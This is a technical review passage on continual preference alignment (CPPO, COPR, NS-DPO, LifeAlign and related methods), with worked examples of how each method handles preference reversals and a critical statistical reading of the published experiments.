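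Suppose that the buffer holds only the pair from the example, with targets of 0.717 and 0.283. If the policy stands at 0.70 when the new task begins, $d_i$ is 0.002. If training then moves the preferred response to 0.5, the squared error is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.717}\big)^2+\big(\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.283}\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12(0.130+0.323)\approx0.226,$$

and $C_i$ is 0.224. The squared error treats movement in either direction as forgetting. Had the preferred response risen to 0.9, the error would have been 0.568, more than twice as large, even though the policy would then follow the old preference more reliably.

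Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$, a positive weight that grows while the constraint is broken. Training looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big[J_t(\theta)+\sum_{i<t}\lambda_i\,C_i(\theta)\Big].$$

It alternates between two kinds of update. Gradient descent changes the policy to lower this sum, divided by $1+\sum\lambda_i$ to keep its scale steady, and gradient ascent changes the multipliers:

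$$\log\lambda_i\ \leftarrow\ \log\lambda_i+\eta_\lambda\,\lambda_i\,C_i(\theta).$$

Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda_i$ positive. Zhang and colleagues set the learning rate $\eta_\lambda$ to 0.001 in the preprint. If $\lambda_i$ starts at 1 and the violation stays at 0.224, the multiplier reaches only 1.10 after 400 steps, roughly the length of the film-review task. Violations on long responses may be much larger, because small changes at many tokens add up to a large change in the log-probability of the whole response. A constant violation of 10 would double the multiplier in about 50 steps. In the ablation experiments, fixing every multiplier at 1 gave worse results, which suggests that the multipliers changed enough to affect performance.

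The multipliers fall far more slowly than they rise, because a squared error cannot be negative and so $C_i$ never goes below $-d_i$. With a threshold of 0.002 and a multiplier of 1, a fully satisfied constraint lowers the multiplier by at most 0.0002% per step. A brief violation early in a task can therefore restrict the policy until the task ends.

Dividing by $1+\sum\lambda_i$ also reduces the weight on new preferences as tasks accumulate. If every multiplier is 1, the new task has half the total weight with one old task and a tenth with nine.

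The estimates of each constraint are also noisy. At the start of the film-review task, the buffer holds about 1,760 dialogue prompts and 740 summarisation prompts, alongside 24,900 new prompts. If training draws its batches of 64 from the merged data, the average batch contains about four stored dialogue examples and two stored summarisation examples, and about one batch in six has no summarisation examples.

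COPR's targets stay fixed from task to task, unlike CPPO's anchor, but its thresholds change. If the policy ends task 2 at 0.60 for the stored pair, the threshold for task 3 rises from 0.002 to 0.075, and the earlier loss no longer counts as a violation. Small losses can still accumulate, although the penalty continues to pull the policy towards the original target of 0.717.

### What each method needs

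| | CPPO | COPR (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Data from old tasks | none | stored prompts, ranked responses and target probabilities |
| Reward model | yes, updated for every task | none |
| Responses used for training | generated by the policy | already ranked by people |
| Critic | yes | none |
| Prompts on which it measures retention | new | stored old ones |

COPR's buffer must hold the text of prompts and responses, which raises privacy concerns, along with a target probability for each response. Zhang and colleagues call the storage overhead negligible because each response needs only one extra number, which is true of the targets but doesn't account for the text.

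COPR measures forgetting directly on the old prompts and has no reward model that could forget. According to the preprint, COPR uses two models during training, the policy and a reference model, while PPO uses four. COPR's training responses do not change, so it could compute the reference probabilities once at the start of each task and then unload the reference model.

Because COPR trains on fixed responses, the policy receives no feedback on new kinds of answer that it begins to write during training. CPPO can generate and score responses to any new prompt, while COPR needs ranked responses for each one. The COPF version partly addressed this by adding an output to the policy that learns to score responses from the human comparisons. Once trained, this output can rank responses to prompts that people have not labelled. The responses can come from the policy itself, other models or people,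 so COPF can also learn from newly generated text. But the added output is effectively a reward model, and its mistakes become part of the targets that later constraints preserve.

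## When new preferences contradict old ones

CPPO's retention penalty and COPR's constraints both treat a departure from earlier behaviour as a loss, but whether it is one depends on how the new preferences relate to the old ones.

In domain-incremental and task-incremental learning, the subject or the kind of task changes, but the old preferences still hold for the old prompts. People may also come to prefer a different answer to the same prompt. A model that keeps its old answer is then wrong, but the usual measures of forgetting would count this as a success.

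Zhang and colleagues motivate CPPO with a COVID-19 example in which new preferences reverse old ones. But their benchmarks change only the subject matter, and their derivation assumes that the old and new reward models agree about old prompts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found that Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparison sets, which look more like a conflict, share less than 1% of their prompts and contain no pairs with opposite labels.

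### One prompt and two answers

Suppose people ask an assistant during an epidemic whether to wear a mask in the supermarket. Answer A is that healthy people needn't, and answer B is that everyone should. Official advice is A at first and later changes to B.

The initial policy gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half. In the first round, 90% of labellers prefer A, so A's reward is 2.2 higher than B's under the Bradley–Terry model. Training with a KL coefficient of 1 then produces a policy that answers A 90% of the time. In the second round, 90% of labellers prefer B, so B's reward is now 2.2 higher than A's, and the developer wants the model to answer B at least 90% of the time.

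| Second-round training | Share of B |
|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of both rewards, with a KL penalty towards the initial policy | 50% |
| CPPO's retention penalty, with both weights at 1 | 25% |
| COPR's loss for the new task alone | 52% |
| COPR's loss with a constraint from the first round | 27% |

If 90% of labellers prefer answer A in the first round and 90% prefer B in the second, adding the two rounds' rewards cancels them out, and the policy returns to where it began. If 95% had preferred A in the first round, the sum would still favour A, and the policy would give the outdated answer 68% of the time. Iterated RLHF, which retrains from scratch on all the comparisons, can also favour the outdated answer. With five times as many labels from the first round as from the second, 90% of each favouring that round's answer, the new reward model would predict that 77% of people prefer A.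 Iterated RLHF is therefore not an upper bound on what a continual method can achieve after a reversal.

The figure for CPPO leaves out PPO's ordinary KL penalty. Without it, the retention penalty acts like a KL coefficient of 2 on fresh responses, and the second round only triples the odds of B, from 1:9 to 1:3. CPPO's sample weights can let the policy move further towards B. A now has a high probability and a low reward, while B has a low probability and a high reward, so α(x) rises and β(x) falls for both. If the weights reached their bounds of 2.5 and 0.5, the share of B would reach 96%. But the weights return to 1 once neither answer's probability is unusually high or low for its batch, and the penalty then pulls the policy back towards A.

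COPR calculates its new target from the old policy, so the target for B, the newly preferred response, is only 30% when κ = 0.5 and the random factor takes its mean value. The supervised loss on the preferred response raises B's probability to 52%. A stored copy of the first-round pair, with a target of 90% for A, lowers it to 27% when the constraint's multiplier is 1. The multiplier grows while the constraint is violated, so longer training makes A, the outdated answer, more likely.

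### Weighting comparisons by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to changing preferences by giving older comparisons less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), starts from a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward also depends on the time $t$ of the judgement:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid s,t)=\sigma\big(r(s,y_1,t)-r(s,y_2,t)\big).$$

NS-DPO estimates only the reward at the present time $T$ and uses old comparisons as weaker evidence about it:

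$$L_{\text{NS}}=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(s_i,y_{w,i},y_{l,i})\big).$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the difference inside DPO's loss, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. The newest comparisons, which are one step old, keep their full weight.

| Age of comparison | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.7$ |
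|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 steps | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 20 steps | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

Suppose that each of the last 100 steps supplied the same number of comparisons, and that preferences reversed for the last 20. Without discounting, the new preference has 20% of the total weight, so the old one outweighs it. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$ per step, the new preference has 65%.

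Son and colleagues also bound the expected regret, which is how much less reward the trained policy earns under current preferences than the best policy would. Their proof covers policies that are log-linear in $d$ fixed features, which is much simpler than a full language model. The true parameters may change suddenly or gradually, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than a known budget $B_T$. If $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, the regret from $n$ comparisons is at most of the order

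$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, while the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for fixed preferences requires only four times as much. The bound approaches zero only if total drift grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

In the synthetic experiment, the parameters turn through a quarter circle over 33 of 100 steps, so $B_T$ is about 3.1. With eight features, the formula gives $\gamma\approx0.94$. A developer would not normally know $B_T$, but $\gamma$ may not need to be exact, since final accuracy in this experiment was stable for values from 0.5 to 0.9. Smaller values did require more training steps.

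Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs according to the current labels. For one dataset of 10,000 comparisons, they took the labels from one reward model before step 51, 66 or 81, and from another afterwards. As the share of pairs with reversed labels approached 100%, DPO increasingly learned the old preferences, while NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50%. The difference was as much as 20 percentage points when the change came late. The two methods performed about equally well when no more than 70% of the labels differed or when preferences did not change.

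In another experiment, survey answers shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to DPO's prompts hardly helped.

These results show that discounting can correct for stale labels, but some of the tests favoured it. On data that switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the step at which the switch happened. Their formula gives 0.76 for a switch at step 81. A developer who does not know when preferences changed can't use this formula.

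Discounting also weakens evidence about preferences that have not changed. At $\gamma=0.95$, 100 steps of comparisons provide about as much statistical information as 39 equally weighted steps. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tries to avoid this by forgetting only where predictions fail. The system leaves the language models unchanged and learns which of several models' responses each user will like. It tracks its uncertainty along many directions in a space of learned features. When its error for a user exceeds its recent average error for that user, it increases its uncertainty along the direction of the failed prediction, which makes it more likely to try alternatives there.

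They tested the system on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After they inverted some users' ratings, the system scored 2.5 points higher than the best comparable neural baseline and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all old data equally or discard it. Because the inversion reversed every rating from an affected user, the experiment is better evidence that the system can detect which users have changed than that it can detect which of a user's preferences have changed.

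### Keeping several memories

Other methods keep what the model learned in different rounds partly separate, usually with adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen model.

*Online DPO* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a fast and a slow adapter on the same stream of comparisons. Both minimise the DPO loss, with an additional term that pushes the fast adapter to separate preferred from rejected responses more widely than the slow one does, and the slow one to catch up. At regular intervals the adapters swap roles if the slow one has the lower loss. The additional term keeps the gradient from fading as DPO's loss flattens, so training continues where COPR's targets would stop it. In a test of sentiment control, GPT-4 preferred the method's text to the reference text 57% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO.

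The continual version, COFS-DPO, trains a separate fast adapter for each subject, then searches for the linear combination of adapters that works best on stored samples from both subjects. Qi and colleagues tested it on CPPO's two sets of Reddit posts with the small version of GPT-2. After the second task, the reference reward model's score on the first task rose from 5.76 to 6.40, compared with a rise from 5.06 to 5.41 in their run of CPPO. Storing more than 500 samples in total brought no further gain. Their theory adds little support, because the theorems bound the regret from below, and a smaller lower bound doesn't guarantee a smaller regret.

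After preferences reverse, the stored samples contradict one another, so the best combination of adapters is again a compromise. Separate adapters do let the developer remove the outdated one, but this would also remove everything else the model learned in the same round.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combine a replay buffer with two other devices. The first is a loss that concentrates on pairs the policy has not yet learned:

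$$L_{\text{FPO}}=-(1-\sigma(r))^2\log\sigma(r),$$

where $r$ is the difference inside DPO's loss. The factor $(1-\sigma(r))^2$ is 0.81 when $\sigma(r)$ is 10%, and 0.01 when it is 90%. Li and colleagues describe it as close to 1 for every pair that the policy has yet to learn, but at 50% it has already fallen to 0.25.

This loss helps at the start of a reversal, because the new pair has a large weight and the stored pair almost none. As the policy comes to favour B, the stored pair gains weight. If training uses one stored comparison favouring A for every five new ones favouring B, ordinary DPO settles at a $\sigma(r)$ of 83% for B, which matches the share of labels that favour B. The new loss settles at 65%, because it gives more weight to the pair that the policy gets wrong, which is now the outdated one.

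The second device acts on the adapter's parameters after each task. It removes the weakest directions of the update as noise, then halves the part of the remaining update that overlaps with earlier updates and leaves the rest unchanged. If an earlier update lies along $(1,0)$ and the new one is $(-3,4)$, the model receives $(-1.5,4)$. This protects earlier learning, but it also halves the change that would undo an outdated preference.

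Li and colleagues tested LifeAlign on six tasks covering dialogue, safety and factual accuracy, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average score after the last task was 37.7, compared with 25.9 for their reimplementation of CPPO and 38.0 for a model trained on all six tasks together. Most of the protection against forgetting came from how LifeAlign treats the model's parameters. By an AI judge's scores, this alone reduced the average drop in score on earlier tasks from 7.02 points to 0.01, while the new loss function alone reduced it only to 4.47. The result is good evidence that LifeAlign retains what it learns across different tasks, but the experiment did not include deliberate reversals of preference.

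Another option is to keep current preferences outside the parameters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the reward from examples of preferences in its input, so new preferences require new examples instead of retraining. Old examples can still cause problems, however. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that behaviour that was optimal before the reward changed can mislead a model afterwards.

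### Telling drift from new raters and noise

All these methods need some sign that preferences have changed. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a different kind of system, and treats detecting a change and deciding how to respond as separate steps. Separating them is useful in RLHF too, because the same shift in labels can have several causes.

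New preferences can appear to contradict old ones by chance. Suppose 80% of labellers used to prefer response A, but only five out of ten do in a new sample. If nothing has changed, a result at least this low occurs 3.3% of the time. A developer who samples ten labellers on each of 1,000 prompts where preferences haven't changed should expect about 33 false alarms.

The people giving feedback may also have changed. Suppose that 80% of younger labellers prefer A and 80% of older ones prefer B. If the share of younger labellers falls from 80% to 20%, support for A falls from 68% to 32%, although nobody has changed their mind. The simulated drift from American to German survey answers in NS-DPO's experiments is also a change in who is answering. Discounting the earlier answers makes sense if the assistant will now serve Germans, but not if the labelling company has merely hired different people.

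To separate these causes, a developer could ask the same people to judge some old prompts again at regular intervals. This requires records of who made each judgement and when, which many datasets lack. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found only one public dataset, PRISM, that combines persistent user identities and preference profiles with numerical ratings of several responses.

The contradiction may also come from the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines cases in which a reward model reverses its choice after a rewording that doesn't change the meaning. Testing several paraphrases would help distinguish these reversals from a change in people's views.

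An automatic detector can easily react to all of these causes. PEARL's trigger for restoring uncertainty fired in about 40% of interactions, so it is better understood as a response to unexpected errors than as a test for drift. Being too cautious is also risky. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) explains that a fixed scoring model may fail once preferences shift, while one that keeps adapting may become unstable.

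### Which preferences should persist

Even when people's preferences have really changed, a developer must decide whether the model should follow them. The model should stop giving outdated health advice, but it should probably still refuse to help with a robbery, even if many recent users would have preferred an answer.

Son and colleagues prioritise present preferences, though they acknowledge that future users will then interact with a model fitted to past preferences. Li and colleagues want models to adapt to new fields while retaining their foundational principles, but their method, LifeAlign, selects its stored examples at random, so it cannot distinguish a principle from a passing preference. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment methods must reweight competing preferences instead of treating everything learned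 earlier as equally reusable.

Another view is that labels are only evidence of a more stable standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses the argument that annotators judge whether a response meets the standards for its context, rather than reveal what users want. Labellers in the mask example may have applied the same standard in both rounds, namely that advice should match current guidance. If so, the remedy would be to preserve that standard and give the model the current guidance. The failure of time steps in NS-DPO's experiments isn't strong evidence against this, because a time step is only a number and doesn't include the guidance.

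Following people's current preferences is harder to defend when the system has influenced those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects people's agency or changes what they want. It also warns that preferences recorded at one moment may misrepresent people's longer-term commitments. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and finds none fully satisfactory. Each may permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

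If developers do not explicitly decide which preferences to keep, the data and training settings determine which ones persist. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, training on helpfulness eroded what the model had learned from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. On another safety dataset, which had a much stronger training signal, accuracy barely changed, from 95.6% before helpfulness training to 95.9% after it. Signal strength is a poor guide to which preferences to keep, however, because people can agree strongly about advice that later becomes outdated.

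Discounting by age has a similar problem. With $\gamma=0.95$, a safety comparison that is 100 steps old has only 0.6% of its original weight, however important it still is. A developer could exempt selected comparisons from the discount and have people review them regularly, but someone would have to choose them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that current practice already relies on a limited pool of annotators to represent billions of users. If the same pool chose the exemptions, its members would influence both how the model behaves now and which later changes of opinion it may follow.

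## What the experiments measured

The published tests of CPPO and COPR never reverse a preference, so a lower score on an earlier task is a real loss of performance in every test.

### Scoring a sequence of tasks

Most of the measures come from a grid of scores, where $a_{k,j}$ is the score on task $j$'s test prompts after training on task $k$. Here is an invented grid for three tasks.

| | Task 1 prompts | Task 2 prompts | Task 3 prompts |
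|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | – |
| After task 3 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

*Average accuracy* (AA) is the mean of the latest row, which is 0.84 after task 3. The name comes from classification, but these experiments replace accuracy with a reward model's rating, scaled to between 0 and 1. *Average incremental accuracy* (AIA) is the mean of AA over all the stages so far. AA was 0.80, 0.85 and 0.84 after the three tasks, so AIA is 0.83.

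*Backward transfer* (BWT) compares the final score on each earlier task with the score immediately after training on that task:

$$\text{BWT}=\tfrac12\big[(0.82-0.80)+(0.80-0.84)\big]=-0.01.$$

A negative BWT means a net loss. The *forgetting measure* (FM) instead uses the best earlier score as its baseline. Task 1 peaked at 0.86, so both earlier tasks have lost 0.04 and FM is 0.04. FM can therefore be larger than the loss BWT measures, but never smaller.

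CPPO's two-task test measures forgetting with the *score forgetting ratio* (SFR). Despite its name, the SFR is a difference, calculated by subtracting the task 1 score after training on task 2 from the task 1 score before it. In the grid, the SFR is $0.80-0.86=-0.06$. A negative SFR means that the policy improved on task 1 while it trained on task 2.

A policy can score well on BWT or FM by learning nothing, so these metrics mean little without AA. AIA depends on which task comes first, because with three tasks the first has 61% of the weight and the last has 11%. In the February 2024 preprint on COPR, Zhang and colleagues found that reversing the order of the tasks lowered AIA from 0.842 to 0.746, even though the final AA rose from 0.774 to 0.784. The reversed order began with film reviews, on which scores were lower than on the other tasks.

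### CPPO on two sets of Reddit posts

In the main test of CPPO, Zhang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with roughly 120 million parameters, to summarise about 63,000 posts about relationships and then about 53,000 posts on other subjects. They rated the summaries with a reference reward model of 6.7 billion parameters, which they had trained on the human comparisons from both tasks. They also computed ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote.

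| Method | Task 1 posts, after task 1 | Task 2 posts, after task 2 | SFR | All posts, final | ROUGE, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.499 | 1.543 | – | 1.498 | 0.237 |
| PPO | 2.629 | 2.687 | 0.080 | 2.612 | 0.188 |
| Iterated RLHF | 2.629 | 2.732 | 0.061 | 2.666 | 0.200 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.833 | 2.823 | 0.040 | 2.801 | 0.196 |
| PPO with LwF | 2.822 | 2.832 | 0.030 | 2.824 | 0.179 |
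| HN-PPO | 2.859 | 2.868 | 0.028 | 2.846 | 0.201 |
| CPPO, heuristic weights | 3.020 | 2.978 | −0.164 | 3.099 | 0.179 |
| CPPO, learnable weights | 3.180 | 3.085 | −0.161 | 3.207 | 0.179 |

HN-PPO, the strongest of the eight continual baselines, uses a second network to learn several policies. The final score of CPPO with learnable weights was 0.361 higher than HN-PPO's and 0.595 higher than PPO's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.595 means a person would prefer CPPO's summary to PPO's about 64% of the time. The lead over PPO is nearly four times the typical ± value for the two methods, and the lead over HN-PPO is more than twice the typical value for CPPO and HN-PPO. The paper does not report how many runs these ± values summarise.

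About four-fifths of CPPO's final lead over PPO reflects how well each method learned the task it was training on, rather than how well it remembered task 1. CPPO was already 0.551 ahead at the end of task 1, when neither policy had an earlier preference task to forget. Training on task 2 then raised CPPO's score on relationship posts by 0.161 and lowered PPO's by 0.080, a difference of 0.241. Relationship posts make up 54% of the test set, so this difference contributes about 0.13 to the final lead of 0.595. All eight continual-learning baselines also beat PPO after task 1, which suggests that almost any restraint on this small policy helped it to learn.

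The improvement on old posts is still striking, because no baseline showed one. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the sample weights. Another possible cause is that both tasks are summarisation, so a policy still improving when task 1 ended would have kept improving on relationship posts while training on others. Training CPPO on task 1 alone, for as long as the two tasks together, would distinguish these explanations.

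Iterated RLHF finished below all eight continual baselines, although it should be hard to beat in this setting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability. In their task 2 run, plain PPO became unstable after about 7,000 steps and its reward stopped increasing. The experiment therefore compares CPPO with retraining that uses a less stable algorithm. Retraining on both datasets with CPPO's own objective would be a fairer upper bound, but the paper doesn't include it.

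On ROUGE, however, PPO scored slightly higher than CPPO, 0.188 to 0.179. The gap is small next to the ± values, and ROUGE is a poor guide to preference here, since the supervised model scores highest on it and lowest with the reference reward model. After task 1, CPPO had the higher ROUGE score, 0.220 to PPO's 0.196, so its summaries moved away from human wording in the second task while their ratings rose. The summaries may have improved in ways that ROUGE doesn't measure, or CPPO may have begun to exploit biases shared by the training and reference reward models, which learned from the same comparisons.

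The reference reward model gave summaries written by people an average score of 2.903 and ChatGPT's summaries 3.242. A policy with 120 million parameters scored clearly higher than people and almost as high as ChatGPT, which gives some reason for caution about these scores.

### Which part of CPPO does the work?

The ablations hold one of CPPO's weights fixed and let the other vary. Their task 1 scores fit into a grid, in which plain PPO has α = 1 and β = 0.

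| | β = 0 (no retention penalty) | β = 1 for every response | β varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 for every response | 2.629 (PPO) | not reported | 2.837 |
| α varies | 2.012 | 2.476 | 3.020 or 3.180 |

Letting the learning weight α vary without a retention penalty lowered PPO's score from 2.629 to 2.012. Zhang and colleagues report that training became unstable, which makes sense because α mostly strengthens updates on responses with extreme probabilities and rewards. Adding a uniform retention penalty raised the score only to 2.476. When the retention weight β varied too, the same α weights raised the score from 2.837 to at least 3.020. The variants ranked in the same order after task 2, but PPO, at 2.687, was much closer to the version with α = 1, at 2.745.

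Fixing β at 1 for all responses lowered the score by more than 0.5 points, which is surprising because the heuristic formulas already leave it at 1 for most of them. The result is possible, since extreme responses can have a disproportionate influence on training. The paper doesn't specify whether the ablations used the heuristic or the learnable version of the remaining weight, which makes the size of the effect harder to judge.

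Zhang and colleagues give no test score for PPO with the same retention penalty on every response, though this is the comparison that would best isolate the value of weighting samples. They do plot its training curve for task 2, where it was more stable than plain PPO but learned slowly.

One sensitivity test comes close to isolating the effect of a uniform penalty. At τ = 0.01, the learnable weights that minimise the fitting loss are close to 1, and with those weights CPPO is almost PPO with a uniform penalty. CPPO scored 3.042 on task 1 at this setting, compared with 3.180 at the default of 0.1 and 2.629 for PPO. On this evidence, the penalty would account for about three-quarters of the gain over PPO and the weights for the rest. The ablations suggest a much larger role for the weights. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the fitted weights were far from the minimum or α and β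 help only when they change together.

The full sensitivity analysis covers 11 changes to CPPO's settings, one at a time.

| Version and setting | Values tried (default in bold) | Task 1 score | Task 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, threshold $k$ | 0.5, **0.85**, 1.0 | 3.011–3.020 | 2.891–2.978 |
| Heuristic, upper bound | 1.5, **2.5**, 3.0 | 2.982–3.020 | 2.809–2.978 |
| Heuristic, lower bound | 0, 0.1, **0.5** | 2.997–3.020 | 2.809–2.978 |
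| Learnable, learning rate of the weights | **0.01**, 0.1, 0.5 | 3.122–3.180 | 2.824–3.085 |
| Learnable, τ | 0.01, **0.1**, 0.5, 1.0 | 3.042–3.180 | 2.890–3.085 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CPPO is insensitive to these settings. That holds for task 1, where every variant beat every baseline, and for SFR, which stayed between −0.151 and −0.169. It holds less well for task 2, where three of the 11 changes lowered CPPO's score below HN-PPO's 2.868. The default also had the highest score on both tasks in every row of the table, as one would expect if the developers chose the defaults by looking at similar scores. In that case, the headline figures would be slightly optimistic. The developers report choosing τ from four values, while for PPO's own settings they used the defaults of trlx, an open-source training library. More tuning might have helped PPO, whose weakness in this test was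 instability.

### Tasks with nothing to forget

CPPO also earned higher test rewards than PPO on three tasks outside continual learning. In one, a language model looks for the shortest path through a graph and writes the route as a string of letters. In the others, GPT-2 completes film reviews in a positive tone and a small version of T5 summarises news articles. Zhang and colleagues present the results as training curves, which also show an unstable PPO run on the film reviews.

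These results support the view that CPPO mainly makes learning steadier. They aren't good evidence about quality, because the measure on each task was also the reward the policy trained on. For the news articles, that reward was METEOR, another measure of overlap with human summaries. A policy that raised METEOR without writing better summaries would have looked equally successful.

### Ratings by people

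For a test with human raters, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL with each method and compared summaries of 100 Reddit posts.

| Writer | Mean rating | Standard deviation | p-value against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.37 | 1.18 | – |
| CPPO | 4.73 | 1.23 | 0.037 |
| ChatGPT | 4.76 | 1.01 | 0.013 |
| People | 4.90 | 1.03 | 0.001 |

The p-values match an ordinary t-test that treats the 100 ratings for each writer as independent samples. The same calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.70 for CPPO's lead over PPO, so the true difference could be negligible or large. Zhang and colleagues call CPPO's performance comparable with ChatGPT's. The interval for ChatGPT's lead is −0.28 to 0.34, so the two could be equal or either could be moderately better. Zhang and colleagues also observed that the GPT-2 models still repeated words and sentences.

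The interval covers variation between posts but not between training runs, because the raters saw summaries from only one model for each method. Another PPO run might have done better. The paper doesn't state how many people rated the summaries or whether they knew which method produced each one. The raters didn't compare a model's summaries before and after a second task, so their ratings provide no evidence about forgetting.

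People ranked human-written summaries first, whereas the reference reward model ranked them below summaries from CPPO's much smaller policy. The two rankings are not strictly comparable because the policies differ in size. However, the larger policy that people evaluated still ranked below the human-written summaries, even though its size should have made it more likely to outrank them.

### A larger policy and three groups of forums

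CPPO's harder sequence uses the three groups of forums from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The policy and the reward model both start from Llama-7B, released in 2023, and reinforcement learning updates only the policy's top eight layers. SteamSHP, a preference model, evaluates the policy's responses. Stanford researchers trained it on comparisons from all 18 forums and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

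CPPO with learnable weights reached an AA of 0.890 ± 0.042, and PPO reached 0.874 ± 0.043, over three random seeds. If the ± values are standard deviations between seeds, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.042^2+0.043^2}{3}}\approx0.035.$$

The difference of 0.016 is less than half of this. With so few runs, the 95% interval goes from about −0.08 to 0.11, so either PPO or CPPO could be clearly better, or the two could be equal. An experiment would need about 110 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.016. The paper gives only averages. Results for individual seeds might help, because a consistent lead across seeds that share the same data and starting point would be more convincing.

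The measures of forgetting are just as uncertain. BWT was −0.013 ± 0.030 for CPPO and −0.017 ± 0.035 for PPO. Zhang and colleagues read these results as an improvement in memory stability, but PPO showed hardly any forgetting. Even retraining from scratch, which almost eliminated forgetting with a BWT of −0.0004, reached an AA of only 0.879. PPO came within 0.005 of that score without any protection against forgetting, so a continual method had very little room to improve on this sequence, although the forums were chosen to be difficult.

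On the Reddit summaries, CPPO's lead was almost four times the typical ± value, while here it is about 0.4 times. Zhang and colleagues found training much more stable with Llama-7B than with the GPT-2 models, which they link to larger reward models being harder to exploit. If CPPO's main benefit is stability, that would explain why its lead shrank with the larger models, but the datasets and judges also changed, so the two experiments cannot confirm this explanation. No policy in the CPPO or COPR paper has more than about 7 billion parameters.

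### COPR when the kind of task changes

In COPR's main benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-7B in turn on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons (about 35,000 examples), Reddit summaries (about 15,000) and film reviews (about 25,000). Each task has 1,000 test prompts and its own scoring model: SteamSHP for dialogue, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model for summaries and a small sentiment classifier for reviews. DPO and most other preference methods had a replay buffer with 5% of the data from earlier tasks.

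| Method | Dialogue | Summaries | Reviews | AA | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO with replay | 0.814 | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.736 ± 0.009 | −0.028 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 ± 0.025 | −0.031 |
| Supervised, with DER++ | 0.817 | 0.774 | 0.637 | 0.743 ± 0.005 | −0.018 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 ± 0.009 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 ± 0.005 | −0.019 |
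| Iterated RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

The AA for iterated RLHF is the mean of its three scores. COPR came within 0.008 of full retraining and scored higher than every other continual method. DER++ is a replay method that stores the old model's outputs with the examples. A policy that used DER++ and only imitated preferred responses did as well as CPPO and better than IPO, although Zhang and colleagues state that all the preference-based methods outperformed the supervised ones.

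If each figure averages three runs, as in the preprint's robustness tests, the 95% confidence interval for COPR's lead over DPO is 0.002 to 0.038. The interval for its lead over CPPO is wider, about −0.02 to 0.10, because CPPO's results varied more.

These intervals apply to one order of tasks. In the preprint, COPR had an AA of 0.774 in the default order and between 0.762 and 0.784 in three other orders. That range of 0.022 is slightly larger than COPR's lead over DPO. Forgetting varied more, with BWT between −0.006 and −0.049. Zhang and colleagues did not run the baselines in the other orders, so it isn't known whether COPR would keep its lead.

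The starting model mattered even more than the order, with AA ranging from 0.751 for GPT-J to 0.796 for Llama 2. Buffer size made less difference. Storing 1% of the old data gave an AA of 0.764, and storing 10% gave 0.784. COPR with 1% stored slightly outscored DPO with 5%, which is useful for a developer who can keep only a few old examples.

If the published averages follow the paper's definitions, COPR's modest BWT also combines a considerable loss on dialogue with a gain on summarisation. An AIA of 0.847 requires $a+\tfrac12(b+c)=1.763$, where $a$ and $b$ are COPR's dialogue scores after the first and second tasks and $c$ is its first summarisation score. A BWT of −0.019 requires $a+c=1.693$, so $a+b=1.833$. FM is 0.019, the same size as BWT, which means that $b$ was no higher than $a$ and $a$ was at least 0.916. The dialogue score therefore fell by about 0.05 or more by the end, while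 the summarisation score rose by at least 0.01 after its own task had finished.

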